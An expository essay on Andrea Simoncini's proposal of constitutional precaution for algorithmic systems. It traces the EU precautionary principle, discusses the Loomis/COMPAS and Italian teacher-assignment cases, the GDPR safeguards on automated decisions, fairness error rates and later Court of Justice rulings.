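# Andrea Simoncini's idea of a precautionary constitution for artificial intelligence

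## The precautionary principle in European law before it was applied to AI

Andrea Simoncini is an Italian constitutional lawyer and professor at the University of Florence. He argues that the law must protect fundamental rights (those that a constitution or the EU Charter guarantees against ordinary legislation) while engineers are still designing an algorithmic system, because some violations cannot be remedied once the technology has spread. Simoncini (2019), in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* ("The Unconstitutional Algorithm"), called this idea "precauzione costituzionale" and, in the English abstract, "precautionary constitutionalism". Both terms mean "constitutional precaution". In his later *Potere cibernetico e futuro del diritto costituzionale* ("Cybernetic Power and the Future of Constitutional Law"), he presents it as a "constitutional reinterpretation of the precautionary principle".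 European law already included that principle and attached conditions to it.

### From Rio to the EU treaties

Under the precautionary principle, if something threatens serious harm, scientific uncertainty about whether the harm will occur or how bad it will be is no reason to delay protective measures. The European Parliament's research service traces the principle to German law of the 1970s, from which it passed into international agreements (EPRS, 2015). The UN General Assembly recognised it in the World Charter for Nature in 1982, and in 1987 a ministerial conference on the North Sea accepted that governments might have to restrict the most dangerous substances before there was clear evidence of a causal link.

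The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN Conference on Environment and Development in 1992. Under Principle 15, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. These conditions limit the rule, and states must apply it only "according to their capabilities". It rules out one excuse for delay but does not specify which measures a government should choose or how much evidence it needs before acting.

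In 1992, the same year as the non-binding Rio Declaration, the members of the European Community signed the Maastricht Treaty, which made the precautionary principle a foundation of the Community's environmental policy. The provision is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which also lists preventive action, the correction of damage at its source, and the rule that the polluter pays. The article requires the Union to take account of the available scientific data and of the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting. Simoncini notes that it does not define the precautionary principle.

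Prevention and precaution appear there as separate principles because they apply to different situations. Prevention deals with known risks. For example, a regulator who knows that a solvent poisons groundwater above a certain concentration can set the limit below it. Precaution applies when the link between cause and effect is itself in doubt, so nobody can calculate the limit. The courts have not always distinguished the two. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the ban on British beef exports during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis, holding that the institutions may protect human health "without having to wait" for the reality and seriousness of a risk to become plain. This reasoning is precautionary, but the judges supported it by citing the treaty passage on preventive action.

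Precaution also has weak and strong versions. The weak version, of which Principle 15 is the standard example, holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. In the strong version, uncertainty about a grave harm is enough to require a restriction, which may stay in force until the promoter of the activity has shown it to be safe. Official texts fall at various points between the two. At another North Sea conference in 1990, ministers promised action against persistent and toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", a much stronger commitment than governments made at Rio two years later. EPRS found no universally accepted definition, and said the main disagreement was over how much uncertainty should prompt the authorities to act. Simoncini acknowledges in a footnote that the strong form has authoritative critics, and cites the American legal scholar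 Cass Sunstein.

### The Commission's conditions

In April 1999 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, asked for clear guidelines. The European Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a guidance document that did not change the treaties or existing legislation. One of its aims was to stop governments from disguising protectionism as precaution.

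The Commission separated the decision to act from the choice of measure. Before anyone may invoke the principle, someone must identify a potentially harmful effect of a product, process or phenomenon, and scientists must evaluate it as completely as they can. The principle applies only if their data are too thin, inconclusive or imprecise to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The decision that follows is "eminently political", because it depends on how much risk a society will accept. The right response may be to do nothing, start a research programme or issue a public warning. However, a lack of proof of cause and effect does not justify inaction, and the authorities should take account even of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

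The European Commission required authorities that decide to act to observe the same conditions that apply to risk management generally. The measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen. This rules out aiming for zero risk, though a total ban may sometimes be the only adequate response. The measure must also treat comparable situations alike and be consistent with earlier measures in similar fields where the science is complete. The authorities must compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting. This comparison includes effectiveness and public acceptance as well as money, and gives the protection of health more weight than economic interests. Research must continue, and the authorities must review the measure as knowledge advances. Precautionary measures are therefore provisional, but they have no fixed expiry date. They last as long as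 the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains too high to impose on society.

The European Commission extended the principle beyond the environment to human, animal and plant health, but not to fundamental rights. In 2000 it treated rights as a reason to limit precaution, because decision-makers have to balance "the freedom and rights of individuals, industry and organisations" against the need to reduce danger. Simoncini instead wants precaution to protect rights. The Commission's method also comes from the natural sciences. It described risk assessment in terms of hazards, doses and exposure, but an act of discrimination can't be measured as a dose. The method can be adapted to some extent, since the Commission accepted, based on a World Trade Organization ruling about growth hormones, that a risk assessment may include qualitative evidence as well as numbers.

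### Pfizer and the purely hypothetical risk

Two years later the Court of First Instance (today the General Court) largely adopted this guidance in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, case T-13/99. In December 1998 the Council had banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed in low doses to speed up growth. It feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant, that the resistance would pass to humans, and that doctors would lose drugs they needed. Nobody had proved such a link for these antibiotics.

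Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, retraces the scientific record on virginiamycin, a drug that only Pfizer produced. Denmark had banned it after a warning from its veterinary laboratory. In July 1998, the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify the ban. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats. The committee replied that the study contained no new information, but the Council still banned the drug.

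Pfizer objected that the Council was pursuing "zero risk" and had put political expediency before science. The court partly agreed with the company on the law, holding that a preventive measure may not rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". According to the court's press release (reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002), this is because the concept of risk entails some probability that the harm will occur. For almost any product, one can imagine a harm that no study has ruled out. If that were enough, the authorities could ban whatever they liked and a court would have nothing to check. The authorities must therefore first obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the urgency allows.

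Pfizer still lost. The institutions did not have to prove that the risk was real, only to have sufficient scientific indications of it, and the court pointed to three studies on which they had relied. It reasoned that making them wait until people fell ill would leave the principle "devoid of purpose". The judges also gave weight to antibiotic resistance being "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", which is the part of the case closest to Simoncini's concern with violations that nobody can undo. Segnana explains that the committee's opinion did not bind the Council, because scientists carry no political responsibility, but a Council that departs from such an opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific level. Beyond that, the court looked only for manifest errors. In *Alpharma*, a parallel judgment of the same day, it even accepted the ban on a drug about which the committee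 had given no opinion, since the institutions already knew enough about other antibiotics of the same class. Both judgments require more than conjecture and less than proof, but neither sets a numerical threshold.

### Who has to prove safety

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed fact, and a party that fails to do so loses on that point. In EU law, this burden ordinarily falls on whoever alleges a danger. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the Communication, consumers and their associations must in most cases show that a product on the market is dangerous.

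Products can ordinarily stay on the market when their risks are uncertain, but medicines, pesticides and food additives need authorisation before anyone may sell them. For these products, the European Commission wrote, the legislature has "clearly reversed the burden of proof" by treating the substance as hazardous until the company shows otherwise. The company does the scientific work. As long as the risk to human health is too uncertain to evaluate, the authorities may not permit the substance, except for tests.

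The Commission declined to make this a general rule. Authorities must consider case by case whether a precautionary measure should shift the burden of proof to the producer, manufacturer or importer. The Commission gave little explanation for this limit, but it fits the other conditions fairly well. Nobody can show that a product is free of every conceivable danger, so requiring such proof for every product would come close to the zero-risk standard that both the Commission and the court rejected.

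In its press release on the Communication, the European Commission (2000) wrote of "responsibility – or the burden of proof" for producing evidence, as if the two were the same. A duty to do research is lighter than a burden of proof, because a firm may have to run tests yet be allowed to keep selling its product if the results are inconclusive. In *Pfizer*, the institutions had to justify the ban on virginiamycin with scientific evidence. The precautionary principle reduced the amount of evidence they needed, but it did not require Pfizer to prove that virginiamycin was safe. Invoking the principle in EU law therefore does not make the developer prove safety unless the legislature has adopted a specific rule requiring it.

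### What "constitutional" adds

A constitutional rule ranks above ordinary legislation. A parliament can repeal a product-safety statute by a simple majority, but it cannot remove a constitutional right that way, and a constitutional court may strike down a statute that violates such a right. In the EU, the treaties and the Charter hold this higher rank, and the Court of Justice can declare a regulation invalid if it conflicts with them.

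The precautionary principle already has some of this force, because it is written into a treaty. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats it as an "inner limit" to the broad discretion of the EU institutions. In *Blaise* (C-616/17), the subject of the commentary *Fact or Fiction*, the Court of Justice tested the EU's pesticide regulation itself against the principle and upheld it. The question was whether the legislature had been cautious enough, whereas in *Pfizer* the company had complained of too much caution and the principle had served as the institutions' defence.

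Simoncini wants rules of this rank to protect fundamental freedoms. He defines them as supranational rules that stand above legislation and prevent violations that are hard or impossible to remedy afterwards. Article 191 expressly provides for environmental precaution, but the treaties contain no matching clause for privacy or equal treatment. He therefore has to argue by analogy, and he openly proposes to draw on a field with long experience of protecting rights under uncertainty.

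### Simoncini's writings before 2019

Simoncini's research subjects include the connection of environmental politics with constitutional law and human rights, according to a biography on the website of the Federalist Society, an American lawyers' association. He has also clerked at the Italian Constitutional Court and taught as a visiting professor at Notre Dame in the United States, according to the European University Institute's profile *Andrea Simoncini*. The University of Florence's *Ricevimento studenti e laureandi* page states that he headed its Department of Legal Sciences from 2019 to 2023 and teaches a course on rights and rules for AI at the School of Engineering.

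Simoncini used the word "precautionary" in his work on technology three years before he set out the doctrine. In *The constitutional dimension of the Internet*, an EUI working paper, Simoncini (2016) disputed the assumption that democracy and citizenship grow in step with the Internet. Experiments in drafting constitutions with online participation, and political mobilisation through social media, had produced ambiguous results. He concluded that technology needs "reasonable and precautionary regulation" between absolute prohibition and absolute freedom, and that lawyers should combine their traditional tools with ethical guidelines. In the paper's abstract, the adjective describes this middle course, with no stated link to environmental law, rules above legislation or the design stage. In 2019, Simoncini cites the working paper in connection with Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'* and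 its account of technology's ambiguity. His footnote on the precautionary principle cites Rio, Maastricht, Article 191 and the legal literature, but none of his own earlier writings.

Simoncini cites a 2017 chapter, "Sovranità e potere nell'era digitale" ("Sovereignty and Power in the Digital Age"), for the claim that sovereignty now takes the form of technical or techno-economic power, which belongs to those who own and use machines run by algorithms.

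## 2019: why Simoncini found existing law too weak against algorithmic decisions

In *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, Simoncini starts from a distinction that lawyers inherited from Aristotle, between an agent, who decides on a course of action, and a means, which helps bring about the result but has no discretion. Responsibility lies with the agent, so until recently nobody would have held a car responsible for a death on the road. Criminal intent, legal capacity, administrative discretion and the proportionality test all depend on this distinction. The law always treated technology as a means, but Simoncini argues that this no longer holds because people increasingly ask machines to make decisions, not just carry them out. He compares predictive algorithms to the oracle at Delphi, which told Oedipus his future without giving reasons.

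The change can be direct, when a public body or a company uses an automated system to make decisions or assessments. It can also be indirect, when people still decide for themselves but rely on information that search engines and social media have selected. Simoncini considers the indirect form more pervasive, and cites the fake Facebook accounts that Myanmar's military used to incite violence against the Rohingya. The article is mainly about the direct form, which he examines through two court cases.

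### Loomis and the secret score

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin set out the facts of the American case in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that compares an offender's record and interview answers with data on similar people and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

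The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats its method as a trade secret. Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, but not how the program weighted them. He argued that this violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him and took his gender into account.

The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and dispute the scores with other evidence, and that the judge had seen the same report as he had. It also set limits. A judge may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that some studies suggest it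 rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. (Simoncini writes that the company must supply these warnings, but the court required them in the report.)

### The software that assigned Italian teachers

The Italian case arose from a school reform, Law 107 of 2015. The education ministry used a private company's software to process a very large number of first postings and transfer requests and assign the teachers. A teachers' union asked to see the source code under the law on access to administrative documents. The ministry refused, arguing that code is not an administrative document and that copyright protected the program.

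As Simoncini recounts, the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, rejected both arguments in 2017. The software in effect decided where each teacher went, so it was part of the administrative procedure and the union had a right to see it. It did not matter that officials and teachers cannot read code, because experts can explain it to them. The court also said that the ministry could use the software only because the law left it no discretion in these assignments, but the ruling did not depend on this point.

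In 2018 the same section of the court went further and held that computer procedures, even perfect ones, can never fully replace a human official's inquiry and judgment and may only assist the official. The ruling appeared to apply even where the law leaves no discretion.

Simoncini thinks the two courts are closer than they look, because both allowed algorithms only as support. The Wisconsin judges accepted a secret method because a human made the decision, while the Lazio judges demanded access because the software made it. He then looks for general rules for such cases and finds three principles in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. He thinks each has a serious weakness.

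### Knowability assumes a logic that people can follow

Knowability means that people are entitled to know that an algorithm is deciding about them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require both companies and public bodies to provide this information. Simoncini points out that knowing an algorithm exists is of little use to someone who cannot understand how it combines data into a result.

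The principle assumes that there is a logic to understand. In a conventional program, the programmer sets the premises and the machine deduces the consequences, so an expert can retrace the steps. A machine-learning system derives its own criteria from data, and often even its programmers do not understand them. It estimates how likely something is but does not explain why. Simoncini writes that a claim to information about the logic of such a system may make no sense.

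He therefore wants algorithms that affect rights to be "razionabile", a word he adapts from canon law, meaning that people can understand them by ordinary rational standards. He does not think accuracy is enough, because he relies on a legal theory in which a rule or decision binds people by giving them a reason to act, and a prediction without reasons cannot do that. Lawyers who think a decision binds because a competent authority issued it will find this less persuasive. They may still want reasons, because a decision that nobody can explain is hard to appeal.

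### Non-exclusivity and the practical force of the algorithm

Non-exclusivity means that a decision significantly affecting a person may not rest on automated processing alone. Article 22 of the GDPR sets out this rule but allows three exceptions: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Simoncini finds these so broad that he wonders when the rule would ever apply. He calls free consent a fiction, because anyone who refuses has to give up services such as Gmail or Google Maps. For decisions based on consent or a contract, the GDPR at least guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. But people can hardly contest a decision whose logic they do not understand, so the weakness of the knowability principle also weakens this safeguard.

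Simoncini thinks the rule would fail even without exceptions, because of what he calls the practical force of the algorithm. Once an organisation adds an automated system to a human decision process, the system's output tends over time to determine the decision. He attributes this to convenience rather than accuracy. An official who follows the recommendation does not have to examine the case or write reasons, and the decision seems scientific and neutral. An official who departs from it has to make an effort and take a risk, like a doctor who overrides an automated diagnosis. Behavioural economists describe a similar pull towards default options.

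This is plausible, but Simoncini does not measure how often officials follow such systems. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin notes that the state's corrections department expected staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. That was an expectation, not a finding, and frequent agreement could also mean that the scores are usually reasonable. To tell whether officials are deferring to the scores or simply reaching the same conclusions, researchers would have to compare decisions that officials made with and without a score.

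Italian constitutional law already restricts automatic decisions. Simoncini cites a long line of Constitutional Court judgments against rules that prevent judges from fitting a penalty or sanction to the individual. He regards legal presumptions as precursors of algorithmic prediction. In 1972 the court still accepted an absolute presumption that certain offenders not legally responsible for their acts were dangerous, and the legislature abolished such presumptions in 1986. The judgments against automatic penalties protect judges from rules that bind them, but Simoncini doubts that they help when a judge is formally free to ignore an algorithm's recommendation but follows it in practice.

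### Proving that the algorithm decided

Simoncini also says that anyone who invokes Article 22 will very often find it practically impossible to prove that the decision rested solely on an algorithm (lawyers call this a *probatio diabolica*). The decision-maker can always answer that the algorithm was only an aid, and that he or she considered the matter independently and agreed with the algorithm.

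*Loomis* illustrates the problem, although it was not a GDPR case. At sentencing, the judge cited the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation. At a later hearing, the same judge said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". Under Wisconsin law, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Loomis could not realistically do so, since the best evidence of the judge's reasoning was the judge's own account.

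Simoncini proposes that courts should treat non-exclusivity as respected only if the human decision-maker can give their own reasons for following the algorithm, or can at least explain the logic it used. This is the closest the article comes to shifting a burden of proof, because the decision-maker would have to justify the decision instead of the claimant having to reconstruct what happened. But Simoncini does not say who loses if the facts remain unclear, and his proposal applies to those who use an algorithm, not to its developer. It is therefore much weaker than the reversed burden of proof for medicines and pesticides.

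A duty to give reasons is also fairly easy to satisfy formally, because an official can look at the score first and write a justification afterwards. Justice Shirley Abrahamson proposed a more demanding duty in her concurring opinion in *Loomis*, which would require judges who consider such a tool to set out its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers.

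### Non-discrimination and the choice between error rates

Algorithmic non-discrimination means that an algorithm may not produce discriminatory results, even if it satisfies the other two principles, that people can understand it and that a human takes part in the decision. Simoncini calls this the missing principle because he finds it only in recital 71 of the GDPR. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble that help courts interpret the articles but are not binding by themselves. Recital 71 recommends suitable statistical procedures and measures against discriminatory effects based on ethnic origin, religion, health and other characteristics. It also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but the GDPR's article on automated decisions does not.

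His evidence comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with new arrests over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. (Simoncini gives the second figure as 25%.) Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

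Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it sorted black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. ProPublica's own figures support this: 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants flagged by the test later reoffended. ProPublica responded that things look very different to defendants whom the test wrongly classifies as future criminals.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified an error in the newsroom's dataset that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasised, but more on the share of flagged people who reoffend, the figure that favours the company.

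The two sides were using different measures of fairness, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the equation that connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the test misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FNR and the same FPR.

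Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 30 of the 100 in group B. In both groups, the test misses 40% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders the test misses (40%) | 20 | 12 |
| Reoffenders it flags | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone it flags (60% of them reoffend) | 50 | 30 |
| People it flags wrongly | 20 | 12 |
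| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 12 of 70 = about 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the share of flagged people who reoffend at 60%, the test would have to miss about 37 of the group's 50 reoffenders instead of 20. Neither a law against "discriminatory effects" nor recital 71 settles which of these inequalities is unlawful, so legislators or judges have to choose.

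Correcting the data would not close the gap in the example, because the data contain no errors and the gap comes only from the different reoffending rates. Simoncini attributes algorithmic discrimination to biased input data ("garbage in, garbage out") and wants developers to correct the data. His remedy would help if, for instance, police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, because ProPublica counted new arrests as reoffending.

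Treating everyone identically can also be unfair. In Broward County, 47.5% of women with a high-risk rating reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same rating overstated women's risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin judges accepted COMPAS's use of gender because they believed it made the scores more accurate.

### How courts have since read the three principles

The education ministry appealed against one of the 2018 Lazio rulings. The teachers in that case had complained that the software sent them to distant provinces even though posts were free in the ones they had requested. In *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*, Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2019), rejected the ministry's objections but did not share the Lazio court's hostility to software. It encouraged automation for repetitive procedures and saw no reason in principle to exclude it from discretionary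 ones. However, it required that the algorithm be fully knowable and that the responsible authority be able to check the result. Companies that supply such tools to public authorities must accept transparency and cannot plead confidentiality, whereas the supplier in *Loomis* could.

The judgment also derived from European law the three principles that Simoncini had set out ten months earlier: knowability, non-exclusivity and algorithmic non-discrimination. Carloni (2020), in *I principi della legalità algoritmica* ("The Principles of Algorithmic Legality"), treats these principles as the second phase of the Italian case law and says that the administrative courts work in close dialogue with scholars. He cites Simoncini for the point that practical convenience is one reason authorities adopt an algorithm's results.

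The Consiglio di Stato also introduces a European Parliament resolution on robotics in almost the same words as Simoncini, and shortens the quotation at the same point. The judges name no author there. They may have used his article, or he and they may have drawn on a common source, so the similarity suggests influence but does not prove it.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU gave the answer on Article 22 that Simoncini was waiting for, in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency and the lender could divide the work and leave the customer without protection. It also treated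 Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not invoke it.

This takes account of the algorithm's practical force, because a score can now fall under Article 22 even when a human nominally makes the final decision. The Court also relied on recital 71 when it listed the safeguards that a law authorising automated decisions must contain, including measures against discriminatory effects. That gives the missing principle some binding force, but discrimination is still undefined. The problem of proof is smaller but remains, because a customer must still show that the lender relied heavily on the score, and the lender usually holds the relevant records.

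In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court addressed knowability. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the GDPR's right of access includes a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The customer must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula is not sufficient. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. A developer can often work this out even for a system whose internal logic nobody understands, so the Court asks for less than the intelligible reasoning Simoncini wanted. If a company pleads trade secrecy, it must disclose the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer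 may see. In *Loomis*, by contrast, neither the defendant nor the judges learned how COMPAS weighted the answers.

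## 2019: the doctrine of constitutional precaution and the objections to it

The GDPR principles mostly protect people after an organisation has built an algorithm and started using it on them. In the last part of *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, Simoncini turns to what constitutional law can do earlier. He does not set out his argument formally, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

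1. Knowledge of a technology's effects lags behind its spread.
2. Some violations of fundamental freedoms are impossible, or very hard, to remedy once the technology has spread.
3. Uncertainty about a technology's possible harmful effects is not a legitimate reason for failing to regulate and limit it.
4. Therefore, effective supranational rules that rank above ordinary legislation must prevent those violations in advance.

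Simoncini concludes by defining constitutional precaution. He argues that knowledge lags because technology develops faster than anyone can monitor and evaluate it, many of its possible uses are still unknown, and AI will increasingly produce accurate answers whose causal logic people cannot follow. Waiting would remove only part of this ignorance, because two more years of monitoring would not make an opaque model intelligible.

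The doctrine depends mainly on the claim about irreparable violations, because without it a government could wait for the harm and then compensate the victims. Simoncini does not list such violations, but examples include the leak of genetic data, which cannot be made secret again, and time in prison, which no court can give back.

Discrimination is a harder case. Zuddas, in *Pregiudizi digitali e principio di precauzione* ("Digital Prejudices and the Precautionary Principle", 2020), accepts that victims can in principle obtain redress, but he thinks the damage may become irreversible if a machine-learning system creates a new category of disadvantaged people and nobody notices until the disadvantage is entrenched. If the harm is irreparable because it is detected late, frequent audits after release could prevent some of it without restricting the system beforehand.

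Simoncini's version of the precautionary principle is broader than the Rio Declaration's. Principle 15 of the declaration concerns serious or irreversible damage and cost-effective measures, while Simoncini refers to the possible negative effects of any technology. His definition of constitutional precaution restores the irreversibility condition but not the cost-effectiveness condition.

The premises do not quite lead to the conclusion. If uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, legislators may act early, but they are not obliged to. The missing step is presumably that a constitution requires public authorities to protect fundamental rights as well as respect them.

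Simoncini also does not explain why the rules must rank so high, though his account of corporate power suggests a reason. He writes that very powerful technology companies have promoted a "mythology" in which the spread of technology automatically increases civilisation, democracy and freedom, so that any limit looks like an attack on progress. Such companies would find it harder to lobby away a constitutional rule than a statute, and harder to escape a supranational rule than a national one by moving abroad. However, the companies' financial interest in this belief does not make it false. Simoncini says that "the data" now require people to be more cautious, but he cites none at that point.

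### Hybrid constitutional law

A constitutional rule achieves little if engineers ignore it when they design a system. Simoncini therefore proposes a hybrid constitutional law, which works through technical design as well as legal rules. For example, a statute can forbid a website to keep its visitors' locations, but the site cannot keep them if its software never records them. He takes the image from hybrid engines, which combine combustion and electric power, and the idea from Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar who argued that the architecture of the internet is its constitution.

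Simoncini takes the history of privacy protection as his model. The law at first provided remedies after a violation, later added preventive duties, and then began to address how systems are designed. Protection by design means that developers build the safeguard into the system, for instance by making an app process recordings on the phone instead of sending them to a server. Protection by default makes the safeguard the normal setting, so it also covers users who never open the settings menu. The GDPR now requires both for personal data.

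He wants to start one step earlier, with protection by education. Universities would teach future scientists and engineers the reasons for data protection, for fundamental freedoms and for a "right to comprehensibility" of algorithms. He calls this the only possible route, because technology is becoming part of people's lives and stopping it would be neither realistic nor desirable. Groppi, in *Alle frontiere dello stato costituzionale* ("At the Frontiers of the Constitutional State"), similarly wants constitutional principles to become part of everyone's heritage, including that of the scientists and technologists who constantly choose the direction of their research.

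Simoncini cites as an early example of hybrid law the seven principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability that USACM published in January 2017. USACM was the American policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. (Simoncini mistakenly calls the association one for "computational mechanics".) Under the principle of awareness, owners, designers, builders and users should know what biases a system may contain and what harm these could cause. Other principles cover explanation, the origin of the data, and testing.

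The principles interest Simoncini because they apply at every stage of development. He says that every developer must sign them as part of the association's code of ethics, but the principle of explanation, as he quotes it, only encourages institutions to explain their procedures and decisions.

He is more sceptical of companies, such as Google, that ask panels of outside experts to check whether their algorithms are ethical or fair. The panel may give its opinion only after the company has paid for the design and analysis, which he considers too late. If it finds a basic flaw at that stage, it is in effect asking the company to write off its investment. Still, reviewers can discover things after release that designers did not look for, as ProPublica's findings about COMPAS show, so late review is a useful addition to early protection, though a poor substitute for it.

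These means do not fully match the definition. Constitutional precaution requires binding rules above ordinary legislation, whereas Simoncini relies here on teaching, professional associations and soft law (guidelines that nobody can enforce in court). He could answer, probably correctly, that binding rules fail without engineers who understand them, but he says much less about the binding rules themselves.

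### What the doctrine leaves open

Simoncini does not say how much evidence of a threat to rights should trigger a precautionary rule. The European Commission and the judges in *Pfizer* required a scientific assessment and excluded purely hypothetical risks, but Simoncini does not say whether he accepts these conditions.

Cibella, in *Il principio di precauzione nell'ambiente digitale* ("The Precautionary Principle in the Digital Environment", 2023), describes a 2002 case in which Italy's Constitutional Court struck down a regional law on psychiatric treatment. The law suspended electroconvulsive therapy and some forms of lobotomy until someone showed that they did not cause patients even temporary harm. The court objected that the region had acted without an adequate technical and scientific assessment. A ban on an algorithm "until proven harmless" could fail in Italy for the same reason.

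Simoncini also does not specify which institution would make the decision. "Supranational" could mean the EU, the Council of Europe or a new treaty body, and the decision could fall to legislators, a specialised agency or a court. He does not specify a sanction either. A court might annul an algorithm's decision, or an agency might fine the developer or order the system off the market, and each sanction would give companies different incentives.

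Cibella argues that public authorities exercise an implicit power when they use algorithms, and that they need a basis in legislation for it. The Consiglio di Stato, by contrast, regards the algorithm as merely a way of working. Because risk management under uncertainty already gives authorities wide discretion, Cibella insists that precaution must not become a way around the law. Her work suggests that a constitutional principle with no named institution or procedure would leave whoever applies it with the same wide discretion.

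Another difficulty is that constitutional rules are deliberately hard to change, while EU law requires authorities to review precautionary measures as knowledge advances. One solution would be to put only the general duty in the constitution or treaty and leave the specific measures to legislation, as the EU already does for the environment. Simoncini's definition allows this but does not require it.

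### Whether developers would have to prove safety

Simoncini does not mention the burden of proof when he sets out constitutional precaution. One could infer from the doctrine that developers must prove that a system respects fundamental rights before releasing it, but he does not say so there.

There is some support for it in Simoncini's work. He wants protection to come before engineers produce the application, and if its effects are still unknown, someone has to bear the consequences of not knowing them. He also rejects the idea that giving people "specific responsibilities or duties" over the spread of technology in itself limits freedom. His earlier proposal that human decision-makers should justify following an algorithm also lends it some support.

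On balance, Simoncini's 2019 article supports placing duties on developers in advance, but not a rule that they lose whenever the facts remain unclear. He uses the weak form of the precautionary principle, which only removes uncertainty as an excuse for not regulating. In EU law, that form does not make developers prove safety. He also does not answer the critics of the strong form. Developers can be required to test and document a system while the authority still has to prove any breach.

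Zuddas considers a rule that would require the supplier to show that an algorithm will not produce distorted results, or that its errors will stay within a tolerable margin. He thinks the rule would make it harder for companies to hide behind trade secrecy and would give developers a reason to control how their systems evolve. But he concedes that predicting the behaviour of a learning system may be close to impossible. He classes the reversed burden of proof as strong precaution and prefers the weak form.

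Zuddas also mentions Article 2050 of the Italian civil code, which could provide a more workable compromise. It requires anyone who causes damage through a dangerous activity to pay compensation unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid it. A software supplier would have to show which groups it tested the software on and what it did about the errors, which is much easier than proving that bias will never occur. However, the article applies only after someone has suffered damage, so it would encourage precaution without enforcing it in advance.

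### The risks that precaution creates

There appears to be no published critique of Simoncini's doctrine in particular. The main objections are to precaution in general, and the best known predate his article. Some recent authors want more precaution. Gulotta, for example, proposes in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society* (2026) that precaution should inform the innovation process as well as the interpretation of rules.

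Cass Sunstein, whom Simoncini cites, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. A ban on a new drug protects patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease. If the principle forbids every action that might cause grave harm, it forbids both approving the drug and banning it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice vivid or novel dangers and neglect familiar ones. In courts, his argument means that removing a risk score does not remove bias, because judges may also be biased and may not know why they distrust a defendant.

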